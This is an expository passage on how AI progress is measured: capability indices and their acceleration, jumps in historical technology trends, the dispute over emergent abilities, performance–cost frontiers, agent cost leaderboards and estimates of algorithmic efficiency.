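where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope were 0.2, to invent a figure, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 88% and a model 10 points below it should score 12%. Epoch picks the set of numbers that best reproduces the scores models really got. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

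Two models that share no benchmarks can still get comparable scores if other models' results link the tests they took. However, as with IQ, equal steps on the scale may not be equal differences in ability. Going from 130 to 140 may be a bigger or smaller improvement than going from 140 to 150, so a change in slope could come partly from the scale.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and found the highest score at each date. It then fitted two straight lines to these scores, meeting at 8 April 2024, the date that gave the best fit. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. To check how much this result depended on a few models, Epoch repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, and two lines fitted better than one on a standard measure 90% of the time.

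The date of the supposed break fits poorly with reasoning models as its cause, because o1-preview came out five months later. Epoch's 90% interval for the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it ends before anyone could use a reasoning model. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same problem for time horizons, which the research organisation METR tracks. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The post puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024 and notes that several models without built-in reasoning follow it. Epoch's analysis of METR's data put the change in October 2024, which fits reasoning models much better.

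Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a tougher method. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the following six months on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks that models solve by writing code. On the first three, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

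That is good evidence of an acceleration but weaker evidence of a break, since several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well. WeirdML showed no acceleration. This may be because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have been training them for, or because the data include only about a year of models from before o1. Epoch warns that the three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in those subjects automatically, so developers can use reinforcement learning heavily on them, and other abilities may not have sped up as much.

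The rate has been roughly steady since then. With data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the records set by reasoning models lie close to a straight line rising 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the other models. Extending the line gives about 165 for early September. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, scored 167, according to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so even the model that saturated Tier 4 was close to the trend.

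These figures are also evidence against crediting the progress to size alone. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest model when it came out in February 2025, was not a reasoning model. Epoch scores it at 137.6, five points below o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier.

### Jumps measured in years

To judge whether a jump is big enough to count as a break, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures it in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, the record has gained 200 units, or a hundred years of progress, in five years, so the invention arrived 95 years early.

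AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals more. A jump is robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point departs from it. The group examined 38 trends, including building height and transatlantic message speed, and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, from 63 separate events. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. Nuclear weapons were equivalent to about 7,000 years of progress in energy per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable to about 2,000 years of progress in message speed.

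AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its finding that 32% of them had a large and robust jump is more like an upper limit for technology in general. Most of the jumps were in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship. Only six trends tracked something close to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could gin in a day, and none of those had a large jump.

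Neither of the AI trends had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Chess ratings on the Swedish list had no such jump from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet didn't produce one in image recognition, although AI Impacts had only two years of earlier contest results to compare it with. o1 also fell far short of ten years. At release, it was about 8 points above the trend line for non-reasoning models on Epoch's index, which is less than a year and a half of progress at their rate.

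AI Impacts' other cases suggest that these advances may still have been breakthroughs, even without a large jump. Penicillin was clearly a new principle in medicine, but it did not cause a drop in American syphilis deaths equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons did not clearly increase the explosive energy available per dollar. Other advances caused a modest jump and then a change in the rate of progress. The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year until just after the first jet-propelled car, and then by 164 miles per hour a year. Reasoning models look more like the jet-propelled car than the telegraph, though their change in the rate of progress was far smaller.

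### When ten steps must all be right

A graph can also jump because of how a benchmark is scored. This is the main issue in the dispute over emergent abilities, where the graphs usually plot performance against model size instead of date.

Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Google's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of adding numbers with several digits. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with between 100 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) did little better than guessing, but the largest version did much better. If abilities can appear like this, the next model might have many that nobody predicted.

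*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered a more mundane explanation. Suppose a task has ten steps, every step must be right, and errors on different steps are independent. The chance of finishing the task is then the accuracy on one step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
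| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A model can improve from 0.50 to 0.70 on each step, which is a lot of learning, and a benchmark that marks only the final answer will show almost nothing. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 then lifts the score from 35% to 90%. The improvement in each step was smooth all along, and the jump comes from the marking. (Real tasks are rarely this tidy. A system that notices and fixes its own mistakes will do better than the table suggests.)

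One wrong digit makes the whole answer to an addition problem wrong. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden jump in scores became a gradual rise. They also found that nearly all the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, appeared under two scoring rules, both essentially all-or-nothing. By scoring ordinary image-recognition networks harshly enough, they made those networks seem to gain abilities suddenly too.

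Critics have attacked both the method and the conclusion. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the formula for deciding which results count as emergent, which divides the total rise in score by the median step between one model and the next. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10, which gives 8.5. That is too low to count, though most people would call the last step a jump. The survey also lists tasks on which scores still jump when researchers change the metric, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation.

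*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) examines whether emergent abilities are a product of how answers are scored. It compares models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text during training. On two sets of multiple-choice exams, it reports the ordinary score, the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth. The last two give partial credit. All three stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, and then improved, so the scoring method can't be the whole explanation on these exams.

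*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggests that jumps can also come from luck. It compares models that differ only in the random seed, a number that determines a network's starting values, among other things. Some had learned to add and others had not, with few in between, even on a continuous measure. A graph with one training run at each size can therefore jump just because the larger model happened to be one that learned to add.

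Researchers have also looked for sudden changes during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked several continuous measures of a small model's output, including vocabulary and word length, and found that they changed abruptly at the same time. Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed that some discontinuities might be real. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports a different objection from Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed new abilities to a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and the model's capacity to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. On that account, the graph may not show a separate ability.

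*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these jumps as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right about many of the original graphs. A jump in an all-or-nothing score is poor evidence that anything sudden happened inside the model, and a measure that gives partial credit is a better way to anticipate the next jump. But the later results make it hard to believe that every jump is an artefact of the scoring.

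But a smooth rise can matter as much as a jump. Someone who needs all ten steps done has gone from a system that usually fails to one that usually succeeds. They may now hand over work they used to do themselves, even though no new principle was involved and accuracy on each step rose by only nine percentage points. The best version of the reply to Dreyfus is that small gains can add up to what people experience as a new ability, provided the system can already partly do each step. If it always fails at one of the ten steps, perfecting the other nine won't let it complete the task.

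### What kind of advance is still missing

Khoja and Hiscott try to work out which steps those are. Khoja helped write a definition of general AI that scores ten broad abilities, and their article considers where GPT-4 and GPT-5 fell short of well-educated people. It sorts advances into three grades. "Business as usual" is incremental research and engineering. A "standard breakthrough" is something on the scale of the first reasoning models, while a "paradigm shift" reshapes the field, as pretrained Transformers did. (The Transformer is the network design behind modern language models, and pretraining is the long first stage in which they learn from huge amounts of text.)

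| Missing ability | Evidence in October 2025 | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | GPT-5 scored 71% on part of a spatial benchmark, people 89% | Business as usual |
| World modelling | Best models barely above chance on IntPhys 2 | Business as usual |
| Keeping track of a space from memory | 60% for GPT-5, up from 39% for GPT-4o, still below people | Business as usual |
| Understanding and producing speech | A small start-up was ahead of the largest companies | Business as usual |
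| Speed | GPT-5 slower than people at some visual, audio and computer tasks | Business as usual |
| Not making up facts | GPT-5 did so on over 30% of a set of hard questions, Claude models far less often | Business as usual |
| Learning new things after training | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero | Standard breakthrough |

Khoja and Hiscott think nothing on the list needs a paradigm shift. They are least sure about the last ability, continual learning. A model's parameters stay fixed once its training ends, so it starts each new session without what it learned in the last one. Developers can give it a long record of earlier work to read, but Khoja and Hiscott think that becomes impractical over weeks or months.

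Their case for "business as usual" is good where scores were already climbing quickly or where one company had nearly solved the problem. They also noted that models were still below human level on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, and argued that models failed at visual puzzles mainly because they had trouble seeing them. Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on one visual IQ test when given the same problems as text. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), so the optimism about that benchmark has held up well.

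The case for world modelling is much weaker. The score is near chance, so there is no trend to extrapolate, and Khoja and Hiscott say only that general progress lifts many abilities and that a large improvement would not surprise them. LeCun thinks the field needs something more fundamental here, and this is also where Khoja and Hiscott's argument comes closest to the first-step fallacy. Mitchell would probably object to the whole list, since she doubts that intelligence comes in separable parts that engineers can finish one at a time.

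The grade for continual learning is a guess about a method that nobody has invented yet. Khoja and Hiscott support it partly with remarks by the heads of AI companies, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who said that ideas close to existing ones might be enough. They know the research well but also have reasons to sound confident.

Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% on his definition by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the same month that AGI was about a decade away. He too named continual learning among the missing pieces, and he thought the remaining problems were difficult but solvable. He and Khoja seem to disagree more about how long the missing advance will take than about what kind of advance it is.

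## Judging performance and cost together

Researchers can't schedule qualitative breakthroughs, and most AI research makes an existing ability slightly better or more efficient, often at some loss elsewhere. Suppose a new translation program makes a few more mistakes than the best one but runs on a phone. Whether that is progress depends on how much the extra mistakes matter and how much people gain from having the program on a phone.

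In 2018, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, six researchers at universities in Valencia, Cambridge and Oxford, built a framework for such cases. It compares a system's performance with all the resources people use to develop and run it, grouped under eight headings.

| Resource | What it could mean for a translation program |
|---|---|
| Data | Sentences with their translations |
| Knowledge | Grammar rules that experts write in |
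| Software | The code libraries it depends on |
| Hardware | Chips and microphones |
| Manipulation | People who correct or guide it |
| Computation | The arithmetic to train and run it |
| Network | A connection to a distant server |
| Time | Months of development |

The headings overlap. Labelling photographs counts as data and teaching a robot counts as manipulation, though both are human work. The overlap does no harm as long as every resource is counted somewhere. The level of skill the human work requires also matters. Brundage, one of the six, had earlier argued that a result represents more progress if a non-expert can get it than if it takes a graduate student.

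Anyone with consistent preferences can, in principle, combine all this into one number, the system's utility to them. In the simplest case it is the benefit of the performance minus the cost of each resource:

U = B(ψ) − Σ Cₓ(rₓ)

Here ψ is the performance and B turns it into a benefit. The amount of each resource is rₓ, and Cₓ turns that amount into a cost. A company might measure the benefit and the costs in dollars.

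Some development costs are one-time, while others recur with every user. Early speech-recognition systems, for example, needed hours of adjustment to each person's voice. Suppose one system costs $10 million to develop and $50 to adjust for each user, and a more adaptable one costs $30 million to develop and $1 per user. The adaptable system costs about twice as much in total for 100,000 users, but it costs less than the other above about 408,000 users.

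The total also depends on whose costs it includes. When a company replaces its telephone staff with recorded menus and voice recognition, it saves wages, but its customers lose time and get frustrated.

### Progress without agreed weights

A hospital and a student may have different utility functions because they value accuracy differently, but both should prefer a system that is more accurate and cheaper than another. The Pareto frontier is the set of systems that no other system beats on one dimension without doing worse on another. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues count a new system as progress if it expands this frontier for some known group of users.

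Take four imaginary systems, with D the newest:

| System | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $1.00 | Yes |
| B | 80% | $10.00 | Yes |
| C | 70% | $12.00 | No, because B solves more for less |
| D | 40% | $0.05 | Yes |

A buyer's average gain from an attempt is the share of tasks solved times the value of a solved task, minus the cost of the attempt. If a solved task is worth $100, B is the best choice, with a gain of $70. At $10, A is best and B loses money. At 50 cents, D gains 15 cents and the other three lose money, even though D has the lowest score and would rank last on a leaderboard. Before D arrived, this buyer should have bought nothing. No buyer should choose C, whatever a solved task is worth.

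The comparison also depends on whether buyers can mix systems. A fifth system that solved 65% of tasks for $6 would be on the frontier, since no single system beats it. But a buyer who sent half the tasks to A and half to B would solve 70% for an average of $5.50. Mixing works less well when the main expense is developing the systems, because the buyer must pay to develop both.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also give credit to some methods slightly behind the frontier. One kind has settings that let users easily trade accuracy against resource use. Another is radically different from the dominant approach and might overtake it if that approach stalls. Neural networks were arguably in this position for years before AlexNet.

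This framework avoids having to agree on weights, but somebody still has to choose the dimensions. If nobody records electricity use, a system that wastes electricity can look as good as one that uses little. Adding dimensions also makes it easier to qualify, since a system that is best on any one dimension is on the frontier. With performance and eight resources as dimensions, most systems could be on it. A program that guesses at random may also be on it because it uses almost no resources. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues exclude extreme regions that no user values, which is sensible but still requires a judgement about value.

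### AlphaZero and the missing dimension

The framework's most interesting test compared DeepMind's board-game programs, from the AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui to AlphaZero, on playing strength, computing and human manipulation. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues converted different chips into a common unit, counting one of Google's second-generation AI chips as 36 graphics chips or 180 ordinary processors. They measured manipulation by the Elo rating of the players a program had learned from, a rough stand-in for how much human help it had.

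Only AlphaGo Zero and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol were on the frontier. The version that beat Fan Hui was not, because AlphaGo Zero was stronger, used less computing and needed no human games. The version that beat Lee was also weaker than AlphaGo Zero, so it must have stayed on the frontier because it used less computing.

AlphaZero was not on the frontier, but Martínez-Plumed and colleagues consider it a breakthrough because it was general enough to master chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

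AlphaZero's advance is hard to capture with any of the measures of progress described so far. Machines could already beat people at chess, shogi and Go, so none of these was a new task for a computer, and AlphaZero did not get the same result from less computing. The advance was that a single method learned all three games, whereas Deep Blue had needed thousands of features specific to chess. Someone who holds the strict view could call that a new principle, but a graph of scores and costs in Go would not show it.

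Generality needs a dimension of its own, alongside performance and cost. When people know in advance which tasks they want, they can count generality as a saving, as with the speech-recognition system that needs no adjustment. AlphaZero, for example, might have a low total cost for mastering Go, chess and shogi, because nobody has to redesign it for each game. But a general AI should also handle tasks that nobody has listed, and nobody can add up the cost of those. If the new dimension were simply the number of games a program could master, AlphaZero would be on the frontier, because it masters three games and the other programs master only one each.

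But counting games is a crude measure of generality. Go, chess and shogi are two-player board games in which both players can see everything. DeepMind also trained a separate network for each game, so although the learning method was general, no single network could play all three. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues accept that how to measure generality is an open question.

Their other case was a collection of Atari video games used to test learning programs. They compared scores with the amount of computing used and found three kinds of system on the frontier: variants of a program called Reactor, a method modelled on evolution, and Best Linear, a simple early method that later programs easily outscored. Best Linear's position is like D's in the table above. Researchers working on the Atari games paid little attention to computing at first and later cared more about efficiency, whereas DeepMind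 had mainly pursued strength in its board-game programs.

Both comparisons relied on guesswork because much information was missing. Neither the papers on the board-game programs nor any of the 20 Atari entries accounted for hardware, and only three of the Atari entries reported computation in full. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues estimated the rest from the type of method or from later papers.

Even with perfect data, a frontier wouldn't show how far away general AI is, because it compares systems only with each other. It can also keep expanding indefinitely on a narrow task. For example, researchers plotted 22 papers on recognising handwritten digits by error rate and power consumption. A chip that reads digits with less power expands that frontier, but it hardly seems like a step towards general AI.

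The framework helps clarify what people disagree about. People who hold the strict, inclusive and middle views can accept the same measurements and still draw different conclusions, because they care about different dimensions.

### Operations, parameters and seconds

Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, made a more modest proposal, which was that papers should report efficiency beside accuracy. They used the name "Red AI" for research that buys better results with massive computing power. They took 60 papers from three leading conferences and noted what each claimed as its main contribution. At ACL, a conference on language, 90% of papers claimed better accuracy and 10% better efficiency. At CVPR, on computer vision, the figures were 75% and 20%. (Birhane and colleagues later found efficiency in far more papers, but they counted any merit that a paper mentioned.)

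They estimate that the cost of a result is proportional to

cost of processing one example × number of examples × number of experiments

The last factor, the number of experiments, is easy to overlook because researchers often don't report it. In one project, researchers at Google trained over 12,800 networks to find a good design. A paper could truthfully report that the winning design took little computing to train while leaving out nearly all of the computing used to find it. Hernandez and Brown's figure of 44 for EfficientNet also leaves out the computing used in the search, because it compares single training runs.

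Schwartz and colleagues recommend measuring computation by counting arithmetic operations. The count stays the same in any laboratory and any year, so researchers can compare new designs with old ones. Carbon emissions, by contrast, depend on the local power supply, and running time depends on the machine and what else it is doing. The number of parameters doesn't depend on the machine, but two networks of the same size can do very different amounts of work.

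But fewer operations do not always mean a faster system. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, warn that parameters, operations and speed can each rank the same models differently. EfficientNets were among the best models for accuracy at a given number of parameters or operations, but Swin Transformers, a rival family, did better on speed. Speed also depends on how many operations a chip can do at once, without one waiting for another's result, and on how long it takes to fetch numbers from memory, which is often longer than the arithmetic takes. The 44-fold saving in operations therefore needn't make EfficientNet 44 times faster.

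Parameters can be even more misleading. The Vision Transformer, an image-recognition network, cuts a picture into squares and processes each square as a unit. Dehghani and colleagues measured the same design with squares of different sizes:

| Side of each square | Parameters | Operations per picture | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 86.5 million | 78.5 billion | 7.17 milliseconds |
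| 16 pixels | 86.6 million | 17.6 billion | 1.30 milliseconds |
| 32 pixels | 88.2 million | 4.4 billion | 0.39 milliseconds |
| 64 pixels | 95.3 million | 0.9 billion | 0.11 milliseconds |

Bigger squares need a few more parameters to take them in, but there are far fewer of them to process. The version with the most parameters does about one eighty-fourth of the work of the version with the fewest. (Coarser squares also tend to lower accuracy, so the saving isn't free.)

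Developers can game comparisons of training compute more subtly by choosing settings that make a network's accuracy climb quickly and then level off early. Such a network may seem almost as good as a rival after a fraction of the training, but the comparison is unfair unless developers have tuned the rival the same way.

Even on better hardware, operation counts don't reliably predict running time. Barba Roque and Cruz repeated an older experiment on a much more powerful graphics card in *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026). Parts of a network with equal operation counts still took different times to run. The original researchers had proposed a formula to correct for this, but it generally underestimated the time on the newer card.

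Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting all the available measures. This is good advice, though it won't produce a single ranking. An operation count is probably the fairest way to compare the ideas behind two networks from different decades, but someone building a self-driving car needs to know how many milliseconds the network takes to run.

### What AI agents cost

Cost has become harder to ignore with AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps, for example by searching the web or running code. An agent may process hundreds of thousands of word fragments on a single task.

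In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) re-ran three published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and compared them with a much simpler method. The agents had elaborate ways of dealing with failure, such as writing a reflection on what went wrong before trying again. The simple method asked the model again, up to five times, if its program failed the example tests, with a little more randomness each time. It was about as accurate as the best agent. Two of the agents cost over 50% more, and the third cost over 50 times more.

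So researchers have a reason to measure cost even if they don't care about money. A leaderboard that showed only accuracy would have given the credit to reflection and planning, when simply trying again could have done as well. (Kapoor and colleagues allow that the elaborate methods may help on harder problems.)

"AI Agents That Matter" argues that researchers and buyers need different measures. Dollar prices are a poor basis for scientific comparison because they change over time and favour companies with economies of scale. Buyers need to know the price, and other measures can mislead them. For example, the French company Mistral advertised its models by the number of parameters they use to process each piece of text. By that measure, its Mixtral 8x7B looked about as cheap as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

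*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public attempt to measure accuracy and cost together. It covers nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 attempts that cost about $40,000 in total. The most expensive run was on the accuracy-cost frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, was on the frontier most often, in seven. Paying for more reasoning left accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons.

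An agent's results also depend on its harness, the software around the model that passes it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. On one web-browsing benchmark, two combinations of model and harness differed by only two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577. Kapoor and colleagues also built a general-purpose harness and tried it on three benchmarks. It was cheaper than the specialised harnesses in 20 of 24 comparisons, but usually less accurate. As with AlphaZero, a frontier for one benchmark reflects the general harness's low cost but not its ability to work on the other two.

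Many of the differences on these frontiers may be noise. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) reanalysed seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks. Of the 35 steps from one run on a frontier to the next more expensive one, 27 gave a gain in accuracy too small to be statistically reliable.

The main reason is that the benchmarks are short. Only tasks that one agent solves and the other fails help to separate them. If the agents are equally good, each of these tasks is like a coin toss. The chance that one agent wins all five of five is about 6%, and the chance that one wins six of six is about 3%. At the usual threshold of 5%, an agent therefore needs at least six wins, even if it loses none. On the 48 software-repair tasks in their main example, that is a gap of 12.5 percentage points, and the gap usually has to be larger because real agents win some tasks and lose others.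 The top run there cost $170.78. Another cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points lower, but 48 tasks are too few to tell whether the cheaper agent is really worse or the difference was chance.

Srinivasan and Menzies also found errors in the published costs. When they recalculated each run's cost from its logs at standard prices, the typical published figure was about right, but one was 11.7 times too high, apparently because the accounting software had counted some stored text twice.

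Most leaderboards give less information than this. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that Terminal-Bench 2.0, which ranked 101 agents on 89 tasks, doesn't provide enough detail to track the cost of each run. Sometimes the obstacle is the expense of testing, as when Kapoor and colleagues left Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 out of one benchmark because they expected the run to cost about $20,000.

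For closed models, the biggest gap is in what the companies disclose. OpenAI does not publish how much text its models may generate at each level of reasoning effort, so outsiders can only compare labels such as "low" and "high". They can see the price, but it includes whatever profit or loss the company chooses to take. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when measured by the amount of text it processed, but in only one when measured in dollars. OpenAI has cut the price of o3 by 80% since its release. Buyers now get five times as much use per dollar, but the price alone doesn't show how much of the cut came from more efficient computing and how much from a smaller profit.

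## The same result with less computing, money or time

Training methods are easier to study than prices, because researchers often publish enough for others to repeat the work and count the arithmetic. The basic measure holds performance equal and compares the compute that two methods need to reach it:

training-efficiency multiplier = old compute ÷ new compute

Suppose an old method needs 600 units of compute to reach some accuracy and a new one needs 200. The multiplier is 3. A developer who still spends 600 units gets a model that would have taken 1,800 units the old way. Researchers call that larger number effective compute:

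effective compute = physical compute × multiplier

Most studies report how long it takes for the required compute to halve. If it halves every eight months, it halves one and a half times a year, so it falls by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, each year. With a halving time of 16 months, it falls by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

### From AlexNet to language models

Hernandez and Brown made an early measurement of this kind when they found a 44-fold saving between AlexNet and EfficientNet. They trained most of the networks themselves from public code, and seemingly minor choices greatly affected the result. AlexNet's standard training makes 90 passes through the photographs, but the network had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. If its creators had stopped there, the measured saving would have been 30-fold.

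Hernandez and Brown also changed the learning-rate schedule, which controls how much a network's weights change at each training step. Under the usual schedule, many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy on the 31st pass through the training data, when the learning rate dropped tenfold. A smoother schedule often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four but barely changed the networks' final accuracy.

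They then estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5-million-fold since 2012. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in physical compute by 25, because the best network of 2018 needed 25 times less compute than AlexNet. The estimate assumes that a saving on a modest image-recognition task carries over to far larger projects of other kinds, such as game-playing programs.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that better algorithms double effective compute about every nine months, multiplying it by 2.5 each year. They argue that AlexNet's accuracy is a low target, and that measuring against it tends to understate progress. Their own estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval for the doubling time that runs from under four months to over 25, or a yearly factor of between 1.4 and 10.

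*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known figure for language models. Using results from 2012 to 2023, it estimates that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty interval of roughly five to 14 months. It puts the total saving over the period at about 22,000-fold.

They fitted a formula to published results rather than retraining the old models as Hernandez and Brown did. They credited better algorithms with the improvement that larger models and more data didn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate technological progress, as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital.

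This estimate is whatever improvement remains after accounting for other factors, so its accuracy depends on that accounting. New methods tend to appear in the biggest training runs, which makes it hard to separate the benefit of a method from the benefit of size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the estimate about tenfold.

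### Pricing an invention in compute

Developers can improve a model after training, for example by letting it use a web browser or having it write several answers and pick the best. These techniques help on different tasks, so their gains in score are hard to compare. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common measure called the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the effect of an improvement.

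Suppose giving a model a calculator raises its score on a test from 50% to 60%. If training the model with five times as much compute would also have raised the score to 60%, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed had gains of more than 5, and some had gains of more than 20.

The figure applies only to the test used to measure it, since a calculator might help a model a great deal with arithmetic and not at all with translation. The figure also leaves out the cost of running the model. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as using about ten times the pretraining compute, but Gundlach and colleagues point out that those models cost much more to run.

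The conversion also requires estimating what would have happened with more training. Researchers usually do this by extending a curve fitted to smaller models. If no amount of training could have produced the same result, the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value, and the invention would pass the most demanding test for a breakthrough.

### Where a single multiplier fails

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tested whether an invention's compute multiplier is the same for small and huge training runs. If it is, an invention with a multiplier of 3 saves two thirds of the compute at either size.

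Researchers took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent, and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text to the same standard. The components included the formula that determines each unit's output, the method for tracking word order, and the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters. Most of the newer components saved less than a third of the compute, and the best saved about half.

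The savings also overlapped. All the changes together, including the move to Transformers from the older LSTM design (long short-term memory, a network that reads text one piece at a time), had a multiplier of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate gains.

Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better training data and activating only part of the network for each piece of text. That brought the total gain to about 76-fold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold, about 290 times as much.

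Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy standard of text prediction and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

A little algebra shows how this can happen. A language model's error, above a floor that no model can get below, tends to fall as a power of its training compute C. Say the old design's error falls in proportion to C^−a and the new one's in proportion to C^−b, where b is larger. The compute-equivalent gain is then a function of compute:

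f(C) = constant × C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If a is two thirds of b, every thousandfold increase in compute makes the gain ten times larger. Gundlach and colleagues found a clear difference in exponents between LSTMs and Transformers, but almost none between early and modern Transformers.

Extending the curves to the largest training runs of 2023 gives this breakdown:

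| Change | Multiplier at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 |
| All the other changes together | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The second row refers to a correction in how developers divide a compute budget between parameters and training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended using most of any increase for more parameters. DeepMind found in 2022 that the two should grow equally.

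These first two changes account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. That supports the view that progress in efficiency comes mostly from a few inventions, with small refinements in between. But the evidence depends on a long extrapolation, since GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest network in the experiments. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale up Transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs, so the LSTM might have looked better with more work. The two changes still made up most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in exponents by 25% either way.

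Algorithmic progress looks quite slow at small scales. A training run of 10¹⁶ operations may have become only about 20 times more efficient, whereas Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would have given a 32-fold gain in ten years. A university group with a few chips has therefore gained much less from better algorithms than a company with a data centre.

An annual rate of algorithmic progress means little without the name of the old algorithm and the scale of the comparison. If a company trained the same kind of modern Transformer every year, each time with more compute, and invented nothing, its measured algorithmic efficiency would still rise by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. It wouldn't rise at all compared with an ordinary Transformer.

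Forecasters often treat capability as algorithms multiplied by compute, so that a thousandfold improvement in algorithms would do as much as a thousandfold increase in hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only when there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, AI systems could invent much better training methods, but the methods would bring little benefit until somebody built more computers.

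### The cost of catching up

All these studies measure how much less computing, money or time it takes to reach a level of performance that somebody has already reached. This catch-up progress can be much faster than progress at the frontier. A developer who wants to match last year's best model can train a smaller model on its answers, while the developer of the best model has no better model to learn from.

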